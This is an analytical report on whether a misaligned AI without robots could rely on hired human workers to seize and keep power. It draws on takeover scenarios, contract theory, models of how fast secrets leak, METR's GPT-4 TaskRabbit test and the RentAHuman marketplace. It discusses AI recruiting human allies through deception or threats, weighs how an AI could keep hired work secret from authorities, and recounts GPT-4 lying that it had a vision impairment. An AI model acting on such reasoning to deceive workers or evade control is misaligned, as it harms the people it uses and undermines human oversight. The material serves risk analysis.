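# Weak robotics and hired human labour as limits on a power-seeking AI

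## What an AI without a body would need people for

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become good at desk work faster than robots have at manual work. They write software, plan projects and handle money, but few machines can yet do what a courier or an electrician does in an ordinary building. This gap matters to one of the main worries in AI safety, which is that a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) might seek power and hold on to it. Holding power requires physical things and somebody to look after them. An AI that cannot build, move, guard or repair these things itself can pay people to do it.

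How far hired people can substitute for a body affects how bad a loss of control would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 it judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, although they were getting better at working on their own. If an AI depends on paid helpers, people may still have a way to regain control, because the helpers can stop working or tell others what the AI is doing.

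### The system in question

The AI considered here can plan, work with software and earn money about as well as a skilled professional, but it has no useful robots. It works as an AI agent, taking actions over many steps, such as sending messages, spending money or running software.

Two published descriptions come close to the AI considered here. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and has every interface available to a person who works remotely. It can direct people and order materials, but it has no body of its own. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, assumes only that the system can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer. Karnofsky's assumption suits this question better, because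 it does not let the AI get around its lack of a body by inventing some miraculous machine.

Amodei's system can also operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, but for now that adds little. International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a San Francisco startup, Aktoria Robotics, was offering companies remote human operators for tasks their robots could not yet do alone. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast AI could expand physical production, manual work lags because physical tasks vary more than the office tasks that matter most to AI companies, data on how people perform physical tasks is expensive to gather, and the real world adds frictions that software does not have.

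### Why hardware needs hands

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the most capable AI systems run on costly chips, which come from a few specialised plants and sit in large data centres that draw a great deal of power and need constant cooling. The paper allows that capable AI may come to need much less computing, which would reduce this dependence. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers how to stop a runaway system. He names five things such a system would need in order to function at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. An AI would have to keep these running, and responders could use the list to choose what to shut off.

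Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI systems without human help would have to keep repairing their equipment, and eventually replace it, just to stay powered on.

The physical work falls into four kinds.

- Building means putting together hardware, or the structure around it, that did not exist before. A crew that lays the floor of a new warehouse and wires the walls is building.
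- Moving means getting things from one place to another and handing them over intact, as a courier does with a parcel.
- Guarding means keeping other people from entering a place, taking what is in it or switching it off. The night watchman at a factory gate does this.
- Maintaining means keeping hardware in working order through inspection, cleaning, repair and replacement. A plumber who changes a worn valve is maintaining a heating system.

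These kinds of work make different demands on the hirer, the person, state or AI that gives the instructions and the money. A building job ends, but guarding and maintenance go on for as long as the hardware matters, and a guard is useful only if he takes the hirer's side when somebody else wants to come in. Maintenance is also hard to learn from a manual. The Tom's Hardware article *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that one laboratory gives repairs away so that it can record them with wearable sensors and train robots on the video.

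The people also have to be where the work is. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, lists overhead power lines, underground fibre-optic cables, delivery trucks and failing servers among the things that few if any robots can handle. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a published conversation with Cotra, he adds that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

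### An errand, a service, independence

An AI with money might buy three different things, the smallest of which is a single errand. RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents hire people, offers to send someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent gains all of a human's physical capabilities by hiring people. But the agent has them only until the errand ends, and only for what the person is willing to do.

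A lasting service is the same kind of work month after month, such as keeping a room of computers cool or a gate staffed. The hirer has to supervise the work, which means checking that it was done properly and correcting it if it wasn't. It also has to replace people who leave. And it faces ongoing exposure, the chance that a worker, a record or a payment reveals the hirer or its purpose to someone who can intervene.

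Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. Nobody sells these, so an AI with money could get them only indirectly, by paying people to build the machines that would replace them.

These kinds of help may not get steadily harder to buy in the order listed, even from the first to the second. Karnofsky notes that a customer generally need not appear in person to rent server time from a company such as Amazon. The rent already covers the builders, delivery drivers, guards and technicians, as well as managers the customer never meets. A lasting service of that sort may be easier to buy than an odd errand from a stranger, but the staff work for the company, which can switch the machines off. The ordering is therefore a guess until evidence from actual hiring supports it, which it might do for guarding but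 not for maintenance.

An AI with money may also face limits that have little to do with workers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) observes that power grids, substations, cooling systems and permits take much longer to put in place than computers, and that capital alone therefore does not determine where AI can be built. Where these delays set the limit, more labour would not help, and an AI that hired every electrician in the region could still have to wait for a grid connection.

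### Allies first or robots first

Karnofsky's argument starts from how many copies of an AI could run at once. For illustration, he supposes that a human-level system arrives around 2036, takes about 10^30 computing operations to train and needs about 10^14 operations per second to run. The operations used in training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn money through research and financial trading, then buy or rent more hardware and run more copies.

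People could still unplug the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but argues that they could use deception, threats or sincere promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and acquire property for them. Because humans would officially own the property, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs work together and want to overthrow humanity, and he calls the appendix with these details "necessarily speculative".

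Amodei responds more briefly to the objection that an AI has no body, saying that people already do many things for others they have never met. This is true, and employers rely on it. But it doesn't show whether people would still do so if whoever gave the orders could not appear in person, sign in their own name or be taken to court.

The human allies in Karnofsky's essay mostly put their names on leases and are willing to take instructions. The essay gives far less attention to physical work. It moves quickly from owning property to building factories and military equipment, a step that would require a large amount of all four kinds of work.

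The opposing view is that any lasting takeover needs robotic infrastructure first. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI, unlike people, needs a constant supply of electricity. Until it can replace the humans who keep the power on, it depends on a few data centres that an air strike, sabotage or a power cut could disable. In the essay's scenario, the AI first gains power in one country through human cooperation, then spends perhaps a year building robots that build more robots, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The project would be most exposed to attack during that year.

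The essay says an AI must have robots to rule a world without humans, but it grants that an AI could dominate the world without robots by "enslaving" people. This is a weaker claim than its side of the debate often needs. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, makes a similar distinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction, including the ability to persuade people to help and to keep going once no humans were left to support it. An AI might be able to take control without meeting all these conditions. Cotra, who thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, still finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while depending on humans for key physical tasks.

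The two positions overlap. The human allies in Karnofsky's scenario eventually help build factories and robots, and the robots-first scenario begins with human helpers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a motive that fits both: an AI bent on preserving itself would have reason to end its dependence on humans, and if robotics lagged, it could pay individuals or companies to complete tasks in the meantime. Forethought expects a period of AI-directed human labour before fully automated factories, for ordinary economic reasons. The remaining disagreement is over whether an AI could rely on paid workers throughout that period without being stopped.

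Lee doubts that an AI could build an army with money and hired workers. Replying to readers who raised Karnofsky's essay, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. He argues that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Enough workers with the right skills would be hard to find, and they would work out what they were building, and some would report it. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* adds that governments can freeze an AI's money, and that people hired online cannot assemble advanced technology from nothing in a few months, however clever the AI directing them. It cites the F-35 fighter aircraft, which took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale.

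These are good objections to the idea of a secret arms industry. They are weaker against an AI that hires people to keep existing computers running, because that work is smaller, needs no new invention and looks like any other business. Neither Karnofsky nor these critics count how often paid strangers turn up, do the job properly and keep quiet.

### The TaskRabbit worker

One early episode seemed to show an AI doing this kind of hiring. In March 2023 it became known that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lied to him. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) retold it as a list of steps the model took. The testers, ARC Evals (now METR), were looking for the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles, which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*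 (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls autonomous replication and adaptation.

The fuller record, METR's *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much people helped. The model's starting text gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card and instructions to hire a human to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed and described the screen to it in text.

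The worker opened the account in about a quarter of an hour. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed to pass the problem to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that line with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and the model sent him a picture of the puzzle. He solved it, but entering his answer brought up a second puzzle, so the model went back to the chat. Before it sent the new picture, he asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. Without being prompted to, the model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was. It claimed to have a vision impairment and then sent the second picture. He solved that one too, but the puzzle expired before the model used his answer, and the researcher ended the run without the model having got into the account.

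METR had deliberately allowed such help to explore abilities just beyond those of the models of the day, and dropped it in the later tests that Kinniment and colleagues report. The model came up with the lie itself, but not with the idea of going back to the worker. The job was data entry and involved no physical work.

Five questions help identify what a story like this leaves vague, and they apply equally to a person, a state or an AI that pays strangers.

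1. What did the hirer buy? In this case it bought one online account, which it could not enter, and the answers to two puzzles.
2. At what price? The model offered $20 from a card that held $250. The bill came to $28.64, and the model added a tip of 10%. None of that covers the researcher's time.
3. How often did it happen? METR describes one run with one worker, which cannot show how many others would have refused or failed.
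4. Who supervised the work? The model tried to check the account itself and could not get past the login page. A researcher sat at the keyboard throughout.
5. Who found out? The worker suspected, asked and accepted the answer. The researchers knew everything from the start, and any of them could have stopped it.

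## Why wages alone do not buy reliable and discreet work

Even on a short online errand, the model in the TaskRabbit episode could not check what it had paid for. Physical work usually takes longer and is harder to check from a distance. Adam Smith described a similar problem in 1776, when he complained that company directors, who manage other people's money, do not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Economists now call the hirer the principal and the hired worker the agent, and they give three reasons why a wage alone does not guarantee reliable work. The hirer cannot see how hard the worker tries, cannot tell before hiring how good the worker is, and cannot write a contract that covers every event.

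### Effort, skill and the unforeseen

The standard model of hidden effort appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), which explains the work of that year's economics laureates, Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström. A worker chooses how hard to try, but the hirer sees only a result, which also depends on luck. When a parcel arrives late, the courier may have dawdled or may have met a closed road. A fixed wage gives him no reason to hurry. Pay that depends entirely on the result makes him bear the cost of closed roads, and most people want extra money for carrying a risk like that. The usual compromise is

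pay = f + k × result

where f is a fixed sum and k is the share of the result that goes to the worker. In the simplest version of the model, the best share is

k = 1 / (1 + r·c″·V/β²)

V measures how much luck affects the result, r how much the worker dislikes risk, β how much effort improves the result, and c″ how quickly the burden of extra effort grows. The more luck matters, the closer k is to zero, and k = 0 means a plain salary.

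Pay changes how people work. When a car-glass company switched from fixed pay to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the rise came from the average worker responding to the incentive, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. But an employer may be able to measure only some parts of a job. In a field experiment in Chinese factories, a piece-rate bonus raised output but lowered quality. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if one important part of a job is hard to measure, it can be best to offer only weak incentives for the whole job, because the worker will otherwise neglect the part that earns nothing. Consistent with this, an American wage survey found that piece rates were common in jobs with a narrow routine, while jobs with varied duties more often carried a fixed salary. Delivering a parcel is a narrow routine, but looking after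 a cooling plant involves varied duties, so an AI that wanted a lasting service would find payment by result least useful where it needed the most from its workers.

Hidden skill causes a different problem, which arises before work begins. If an employer cannot tell good applicants from bad ones and offers a wage suited to the average applicant, the best applicants go elsewhere and the average falls. Akerlof, Spence and Stiglitz won the 2001 economics prize for studying markets in which one side knows more than the other. Tests help only as far as they measure the relevant skill. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considers an employer who sees a worker's test score but not the worker's skill. The employer's best estimate of that skill is a weighted average of the worker's score and the mean for all workers, with more weight on the mean when the test is noisier.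 An AI could check certificates and interview applicants, but it would still be unsure of a welder's skill until it had seen the welder's work.

Contracts also cannot cover events nobody thought of. A maintenance contract can specify which filters to replace and when, but not what to do in every flood or strike. Hart argued that when a contract cannot specify what to do, it should specify who decides. The Nobel Prize's *Contract theory* (2016), a popular account of the same work, describes how Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this to public services in 1997. When a contract cannot specify quality properly, a private contractor has a strong reason to cut costs, including in ways that lower quality. They were particularly concerned about prisons, where the problem is close to that of hiring guards.

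### Bonuses, references and courts

Employers have remedies for these problems, but most depend on the worker and the hirer being able to find each other afterwards. In the Academy's model, the worker responds to a promised bonus because a court can verify the result and enforce the promise. Without a court, he has to either trust a hirer he cannot trace or ask for the money in advance, which leaves the hirer nothing to withhold. Small, frequent payments reduce this problem, but they suit errands better than a year of maintenance, where bad work may not show until the following winter.

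Reputation can replace a bonus as a reason to work hard. In Holmström's model of careers, workers on fixed wages still work hard because future employers will judge their ability by today's results. In the two-period version, they make only the minimum effort in the last period because they have no future job to gain. This incentive depends on future employers learning about the work, but a worker cannot put a secret job on his CV, and a reference from a hirer nobody can identify has little value.

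Hart stressed ownership as the remedy, since whoever owns the equipment decides whatever the contract left open. An AI cannot own equipment in its own name. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as corporations do. They aim to make a destructive conflict between humans and AIs less likely, but their proposal also shows which rights an AI that hires people now lacks. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* takes a more cautious route to the same end. Courts would have to depart from current practice to enforce an AI's rights, so the essay's plan relies on a human whose contract rights courts already protect.

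A misaligned AI could also hire workers through a legal employer, a person or company that signs their contracts and is legally responsible for them. The workers would then have ordinary jobs and could sue or be sued in the usual way. But the AI could not go to court to enforce its own agreement with the employer, who would hold title to the equipment and control the bank account, and could keep both. The prospect of further payments might prevent this, as it often does between businesses that never go to court. Even so, the AI's weakest contract would be with the party that could do the most harm by breaking it.

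### How far constant attention reaches

An AI does have more time than human managers to monitor workers. It could read every message, look at every photograph and follow each job from start to finish. The extra signals can help to separate effort from luck, and Holmström proved in 1979 that, in a job with a single task, pay should reflect any signal that adds information about effort. An AI that followed twenty couriers through the same streets could tell whether a delay was due to a closed road or a slow courier, which reduces V in the formula above. It could also answer questions at any hour, so the contract would not need to cover as many situations in advance.

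However, the Academy's account gives several reasons why a hirer may be unable to pay for effort directly. The hirer may not see what the worker does, the right action may be hard to describe in advance, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Cameras mainly address the first. They can also worsen the problem with piece rates, because a worker whose pay depends on what the camera shows has a reason to neglect what it can't show, such as whether the connections behind a closed panel are tight.

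Supervision by an AI would probably remove much of the problem in work that produces data, but little of it in work that depends on loyalty. Computers report their own temperatures and faults, so an AI might know sooner than the technician whether a repair had worked. Video can confirm that a guard is at the gate, but not what he will do if officials arrive with a court order. Supervision also helps only if the manager remembers its own rules. Luna, an AI manager run by the company Andon Labs, failed to remember its own attendance policy.

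### Twenty steps in a row

Small failures add up when a job has many steps. Kremer's model takes its name from the O-rings, the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. In the model, production consists of n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's full value that survives his task on average. Leaving out capital, expected output is proportional to

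q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

so one very bad worker can ruin the work of everyone else. Kremer gives the example of an economy in which the skill of workers halves in just two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by three quarters, even though everybody else works as well as before.

Suppose a job has twenty steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, and the job fails if any step fails. The chance of finishing is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the hirer puts two independent workers on every step and needs only one of them to succeed, each step's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The chance of finishing the job then rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

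Kremer's model rules out replacing one good worker with several mediocre ones, so it does not allow this fix. He gives chefs and quarterbacks as examples of jobs where two poor workers cannot replace a good one. Hiring a second person works for tasks like delivering a spare part, where another courier can bring a replacement. It also depends on two assumptions that an AI could not take for granted.

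One assumption is that the two workers fail independently. If the AI sends both of them the same wrong instructions, the second worker doesn't help. If half of the 10% failure rate comes from causes that stop both workers, hiring a second one raises the chance of completing a step to about 95% instead of 99%, and the chance of completing the whole job to 34%. The other assumption is that failure is visible. A hirer who receives two pieces of work and cannot tell which is good has to pick one, and the chance of completing the job falls back to 12%.

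Where failures are visible at once, however, the hirer can hire one worker per step and call a second only when the first fails. That gives the same 82% with an average of 22 workers instead of 40, provided that there is time for another attempt and the first worker has not broken anything. Kremer discusses a related case, in which workers notice mistakes at each stage and stop before wasting more effort on a defective item. He finds that the best workers end up at the later stages, where a mistake destroys more value. The hirer can also look for better workers. If each worker succeeds 97% of the time, a single worker on each of the twenty steps finishes the job 54% of the time. The AI has the money to pay such workers, but it still has to recognise them.

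### The chance that somebody talks

Each extra worker is another person who may tell someone about the work. Suppose every worker knows something worth reporting and has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is 18% with twenty workers (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 33% with forty.

| Way of hiring for 20 steps | Workers | Job succeeds | Somebody talks within a year | Job succeeds and nobody talks |
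|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker per step | 20 | 12% | 18% | 10% |
| Two workers on every step | 40 | 82% | 33% | 55% |
| A second worker only after a visible failure | 22 on average | 82% | 20% | 66% |

On these invented numbers, the extra workers are worth the risk to the hirer over a single year, but the risk grows with time. With forty people who know, the chance of at least one disclosure in five years is 87%. With a staff of twenty, it is 63% if nobody leaves. If half the staff leave each year and the hirer replaces them, it rises to 87%, because the people who quit still know.

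The chance of disclosure also depends on whether the workers act independently. If they are close friends who would all stay silent or all speak, the chance of any disclosure in a year is nearer to 1% than to 18%. But if one worker's doubts spread to the others, the chance is higher than 18%.

The 1% is only for illustration, and the best-known attempt to measure such a rate came out far lower. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that theories such as the faked moon landing would need too many people to keep quiet. If N people know a secret and each has a yearly chance p of giving it away, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

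L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it became public. PRISM, with up to 30,000 people over six years, gave a p of about 4 in a million, and so did Tuskegee. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave 245 in a million. Using the lowest figure, Grimes calculated that at most about 1,250 people could share a secret for ten years while keeping the chance of exposure below 5%.

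The illustrative 1% is 40 to 2,400 times these estimates. If Grimes is right, the chance that forty workers who know something reportable would expose their hirer in a year is at most 1%, and perhaps only one in 6,000, a risk an AI could accept.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) gives good reasons not to rely on Grimes's numbers, partly by building on an earlier critique by the philosopher M Dentith. Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not, which makes p too high. He also counted the staff of whole institutions when few of them can have known, which makes p too low. The people who spoke up had not been conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, reported FBI fraud in which he had taken no part. A leak also does not reliably end a secret. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors for years before the scandal broke.

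The estimate of p depends heavily on how many people are assumed to have known. Grimes mentions that 28 FBI analysts were involved in the discredited hair analysis. If only they knew, the same method gives a p of about 0.4% a year, not far from the illustrative figure. PRISM would give 1% only if about twelve people had known. We can't tell from these three cases whether the true rate is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The cases also concern salaried staff who had careers to protect and worked for employers they could name.

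Grimes's formula treats the yearly chance of a leak as a rate, so at 1% per person it gives 28% for forty workers instead of 33%. The original version also gave wrong results when the number of people changed over time, showing the chance of past exposure falling as conspirators died. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this without changing the conclusions for a constant number of people. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected version and describes the process as memoryless, meaning that a person who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to leak it as on the first day. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it may not hold for a worker who has just lost his job.

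### Secrecy against control

Checking on workers also leaves traces that can expose the hirer. Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013) examines this conflict between supervision and secrecy in violent underground groups. Like employers, the leaders of these groups must delegate to people whose effort they can't easily observe and whose aims differ somewhat from their own. Secrecy makes it easy for followers to spend money or choose targets as they like. To prevent this, leaders need reports, accounts and contact with their people, all of which the authorities may find. A group therefore usually has to give up some secrecy to gain more control, and vice versa.

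According to Marone's (2014) review, Shapiro's book draws on 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups active since 1880, internal papers that soldiers captured from al-Qaeda in Iraq, and comparisons of several groups within the same conflict in Russia, Northern Ireland and the Palestinian territories. The groups were surprisingly bureaucratic. Al-Qaeda, for example, audited its spending and had employment contracts with rules about holidays. People who write memoirs may not be typical, but Shapiro argues that they would be inclined to leave out quarrels and paperwork, so there was probably more of both than the memoirs show.

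Marone also points to the Provisional IRA as an exception. It reorganised itself between 1976 and 1979 and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to "new organizational technology" and says such innovations seem relatively rare, but Marone fairly asks what counts as one.

An AI manager might loosen the trade-off between control and secrecy, because it could supervise a hundred people without meeting any of them or employing middle managers who might defect. But close supervision produces many conversations, and the worker has a record of each one on his phone. Paid strangers also share even fewer of the hirer's aims than a group's own members do, which in Shapiro's account makes control more necessary. It is an open question whether AI loosens the trade-off or only moves the records to other people's phones, and it can't be settled from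 the memoirs of nineteenth-century anarchists.

### Workers with nothing to report

Most workers would know nothing reportable, although the exposure sums assume that they do. An electrician who wires a rented building, or a driver who delivers twelve crates of ordinary equipment, has just done a lawful job. Grimes says that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception count towards N, and Hagen stresses that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. If just two of the forty workers know anything, the yearly chance of disclosure falls from 33% to 2%, and if none do, it falls to zero.

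This is a strong objection, and it seems right for much building, moving and maintenance. It does not apply to every job, since a paid saboteur knows the act is a crime. It also covers only what workers reveal. Grimes's calculation leaves out discovery by outsiders, who might follow a payment or question a permit without any worker's help. And knowledge that was harmless when a worker got it can become worth reporting later. Once the authorities announce that they are looking for computers controlled by a runaway AI, the electrician may remember an address, and he has no reason to keep it to himself.

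Workers who do not know what a job is for are also less useful to the hirer. They cannot sensibly fill gaps in their instructions, so they have to ask more often or guess. More importantly, they have no reason to take the hirer's side. A technician who believes he works for an ordinary company will shut the machines down when that company or a court tells him to, and an honest guard will open the gate to the police.

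## RentAHuman: an open marketplace where AI agents post errands

A worker can fetch a parcel without knowing what is in it or caring who gets it. Single errands should therefore be the easiest physical work for an AI to buy, and a website called RentAHuman has sold them since February 2026. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, built it with his co-founder Patricia Tani. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) compares it to a bare-bones version of the freelance sites Fiverr and Upwork. The main difference is that software can do the hiring.

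### From listing to payment

A person can post a task on a web page. A program can use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one piece of software accepts from another. An AI agent can also connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving AI models access to outside tools. With either one, the software can search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, post a task and track it until it is finished.

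The poster sets the task, the place, the budget and the proof required. People apply, and the poster or its AI agent picks one. RentAHuman holds the money in escrow until the poster has looked at the proof and approved the work.

Escrow partly substitutes for the courts, which an AI hirer cannot use. But the hirer decides whether the proof that a job was done is good enough, which shifts much of the risk to the worker. The proof also has limits for the hirer, since a photograph can show that a shopfront exists but not how well someone has repaired a pump.

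Payments on RentAHuman still go through ordinary financial institutions. JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, as of July, the site settled payments by card and bank transfer. Its author, an Iranian lawyer, learned while registering that paid tasks were not available in Iran. An AI that hires this way can reach only workers whom banks will serve, and each payment leaves a record with a payment company.

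### Profiles and people

Most of the numbers RentAHuman publishes are counts of sign-ups, and its homepage gives no number for completed jobs. Two weeks after the launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers. By July the figure was over 776,000, according to JURIST, and in early December the homepage advertised more than 787,000 profiles and listed over 100 countries. Growth had almost stopped by then, with about 11,000 profiles added in five months.

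The site may also have far fewer users than profiles. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI software, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. Christopher Helm, a researcher and one of the newspaper's sources, found that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. He downloaded 500,000 profiles in February, and more than 400,000 of them were duplicates. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* describes a leak in March that exposed 187,714 email addresses. That number is also consistent with a user base well below the advertised one, although the leak may not have included every user.

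Helm found a zero under "Total Bookings" on every profile, and none of the hundreds of users he contacted had received a job. Artificial Studio's conclusion that nobody had completed any work through the site is probably too strong. The site's software handles direct bookings separately from listings that people apply for, so the zeros might mean only that nobody had used direct booking. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* names one worker who was paid, although he was the head of an AI startup and the job was to check some computer files. According to Futurism, holding up a sign in public became the typical job, but Gadget Review describes the most heavily promoted version as a contest in which three people won money and everyone else worked unpaid.

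Y Combinator, an investor in RentAHuman, claims in its online profile of the company that monthly revenue reached $20,000 within two weeks of launch. That figure does not show how much work people did, because the site sold verification badges for $10 a month and 2,000 subscribers would have brought in the whole sum.

### 303 listings on one afternoon

The best evidence about the tasks themselves comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), by two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar. They downloaded all 303 listings that were publicly visible at one moment on 20 February, the oldest from 5 February. Two people separately read every listing and marked those that raised a security concern. They disagreed about 24 and settled these by discussion, leaving a listing unmarked if they still could not agree. Their agreement score, Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is the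 agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings that offered about a million dollars each. More than a third of the listings paid under $10. Although the site promises to give an AI a body, workers could do 91.7% of the tasks remotely. Some "remote" tasks may still have involved going outdoors with a camera, but few tasks required a worker to be at a particular address.

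Of the 303 listings, 99 came through programmatic channels, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The researchers infer from the site's login system that it assigns these labels itself, so a poster cannot simply choose one. The 99 also appeared in quick bursts, with a median gap of four minutes between consecutive listings, against 34 minutes for those posted through the web page. One account posted 20 listings under three names, one of them "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds.

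This is good evidence of automation, but it does not prove that an AI acted alone. A programmer can write twenty listings and post them with a simple script, and somebody using an AI agent through MCP may approve every step before it happens. The site's own labels do not help, because they described 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 in the programmatic group. The count could also miss AI agents, since one that operates a web browser would look like an ordinary visitor. The 99 are therefore a minimum for automated posting, but they set no firm minimum or maximum for how many AIs were hiring on their own initiative.

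An MCP account named Clawdia posted an errand asking somebody to bring a cold soft drink to a man at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar counted this as a security concern, describing it as software ordering a physical delivery with no apparent human review. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes more of the listing, in which the agent calls the man "my human David". David was the agent's own user and may well have asked for the drink.

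Another automated account posted listings asking workers to phone a public institution, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. At least one listing gave the address 127.0.0.1, which on any computer refers to that same computer, so a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the answer to his own machine. The authors reasonably take the address as a sign that no person had written the listing with care. It is also a sign of poor supervision, because the hirer could not have received the answer it asked for.

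### Thousands of applicants, few jobs

A single listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings together offered 12,049 places. Posters had filled 295 of those places, or about 2.4%. Nearly two thirds of the filled places belonged to nine listings, mostly for social media activity such as following an account. Posters had marked 37 listings as complete, but 35 of these had no filled places.

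Mehta and Deshkumar give several figures that do not agree with one another.

| Quantity | One figure in the study | A figure that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of places filled | 0.8% | 2.4% (295 of 12,049) |
| Applications received | 50,953 | 29,953 |
| On-site listings | 14, which is 4.6% of 303 | 8.3%, which would be 25 |
| Abusive listings | 35 when counted by type | 51 when counted by the screening rules |

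They also treat the 295 filled places as 295 listings and conclude that posters had at least partly filled 97.4% of all listings. This cannot be right, because 168 listings were still open and another 50 had been cancelled. The errors affect the exact rate, but applications still far outnumber filled places, since even the lower total for applications gives about 100 for every filled place.

The authors suspect that many of the 35 empty "completed" listings conceal unpaid work. To test this, one author applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. Applicants had to do the task first and send a screenshot. The author did so, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The authors call this pattern "engage-then-ghost" and consider it widespread.

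One trial cannot show how often posters get work from applicants without hiring them. A poster might also close a listing after losing interest, finding someone elsewhere or paying outside the site, and the researchers could not see private messages. If the researchers' explanation is right, people did the work for some of the unfilled places. The trick is of limited use to a hirer in any case, because a hopeful applicant may provide a click, but few would wire a building as part of an application.

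The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts how Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days looking for work on RentAHuman. He set his rate at $5 an hour, but no AI agent approached him. He applied for a $10 task that involved listening to a podcast and posting about it, and heard nothing. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

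Rogers's last attempt was a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi at his own expense to collect them, but the contact changed the meeting point during the ride, and the flyers were not ready when he arrived. The Decoder reports that he earned nothing and that every task he tried turned out to be advertising for an AI startup. Rogers was willing to work, but the flyer job failed because the hirer had not organised it.

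A constantly attentive AI manager ought to be good at avoiding that sort of failure. Adi was attentive, but it sent its reminders to somebody who had not agreed to the job. In another example, reported by Gadget Review, a $40 request to collect a parcel in San Francisco drew 30 applicants but was still unfinished after two days. Finding applicants was apparently easier than choosing one and making sure that person collected the parcel.

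### What a marketplace can screen out

Mehta and Deshkumar found six types of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. Cases under the same label can differ widely in seriousness. The twelve cases of reconnaissance include seven listings from the system for workers to telephone a public institution about its opening hours, and one listing for a worker to find and contact a named person.

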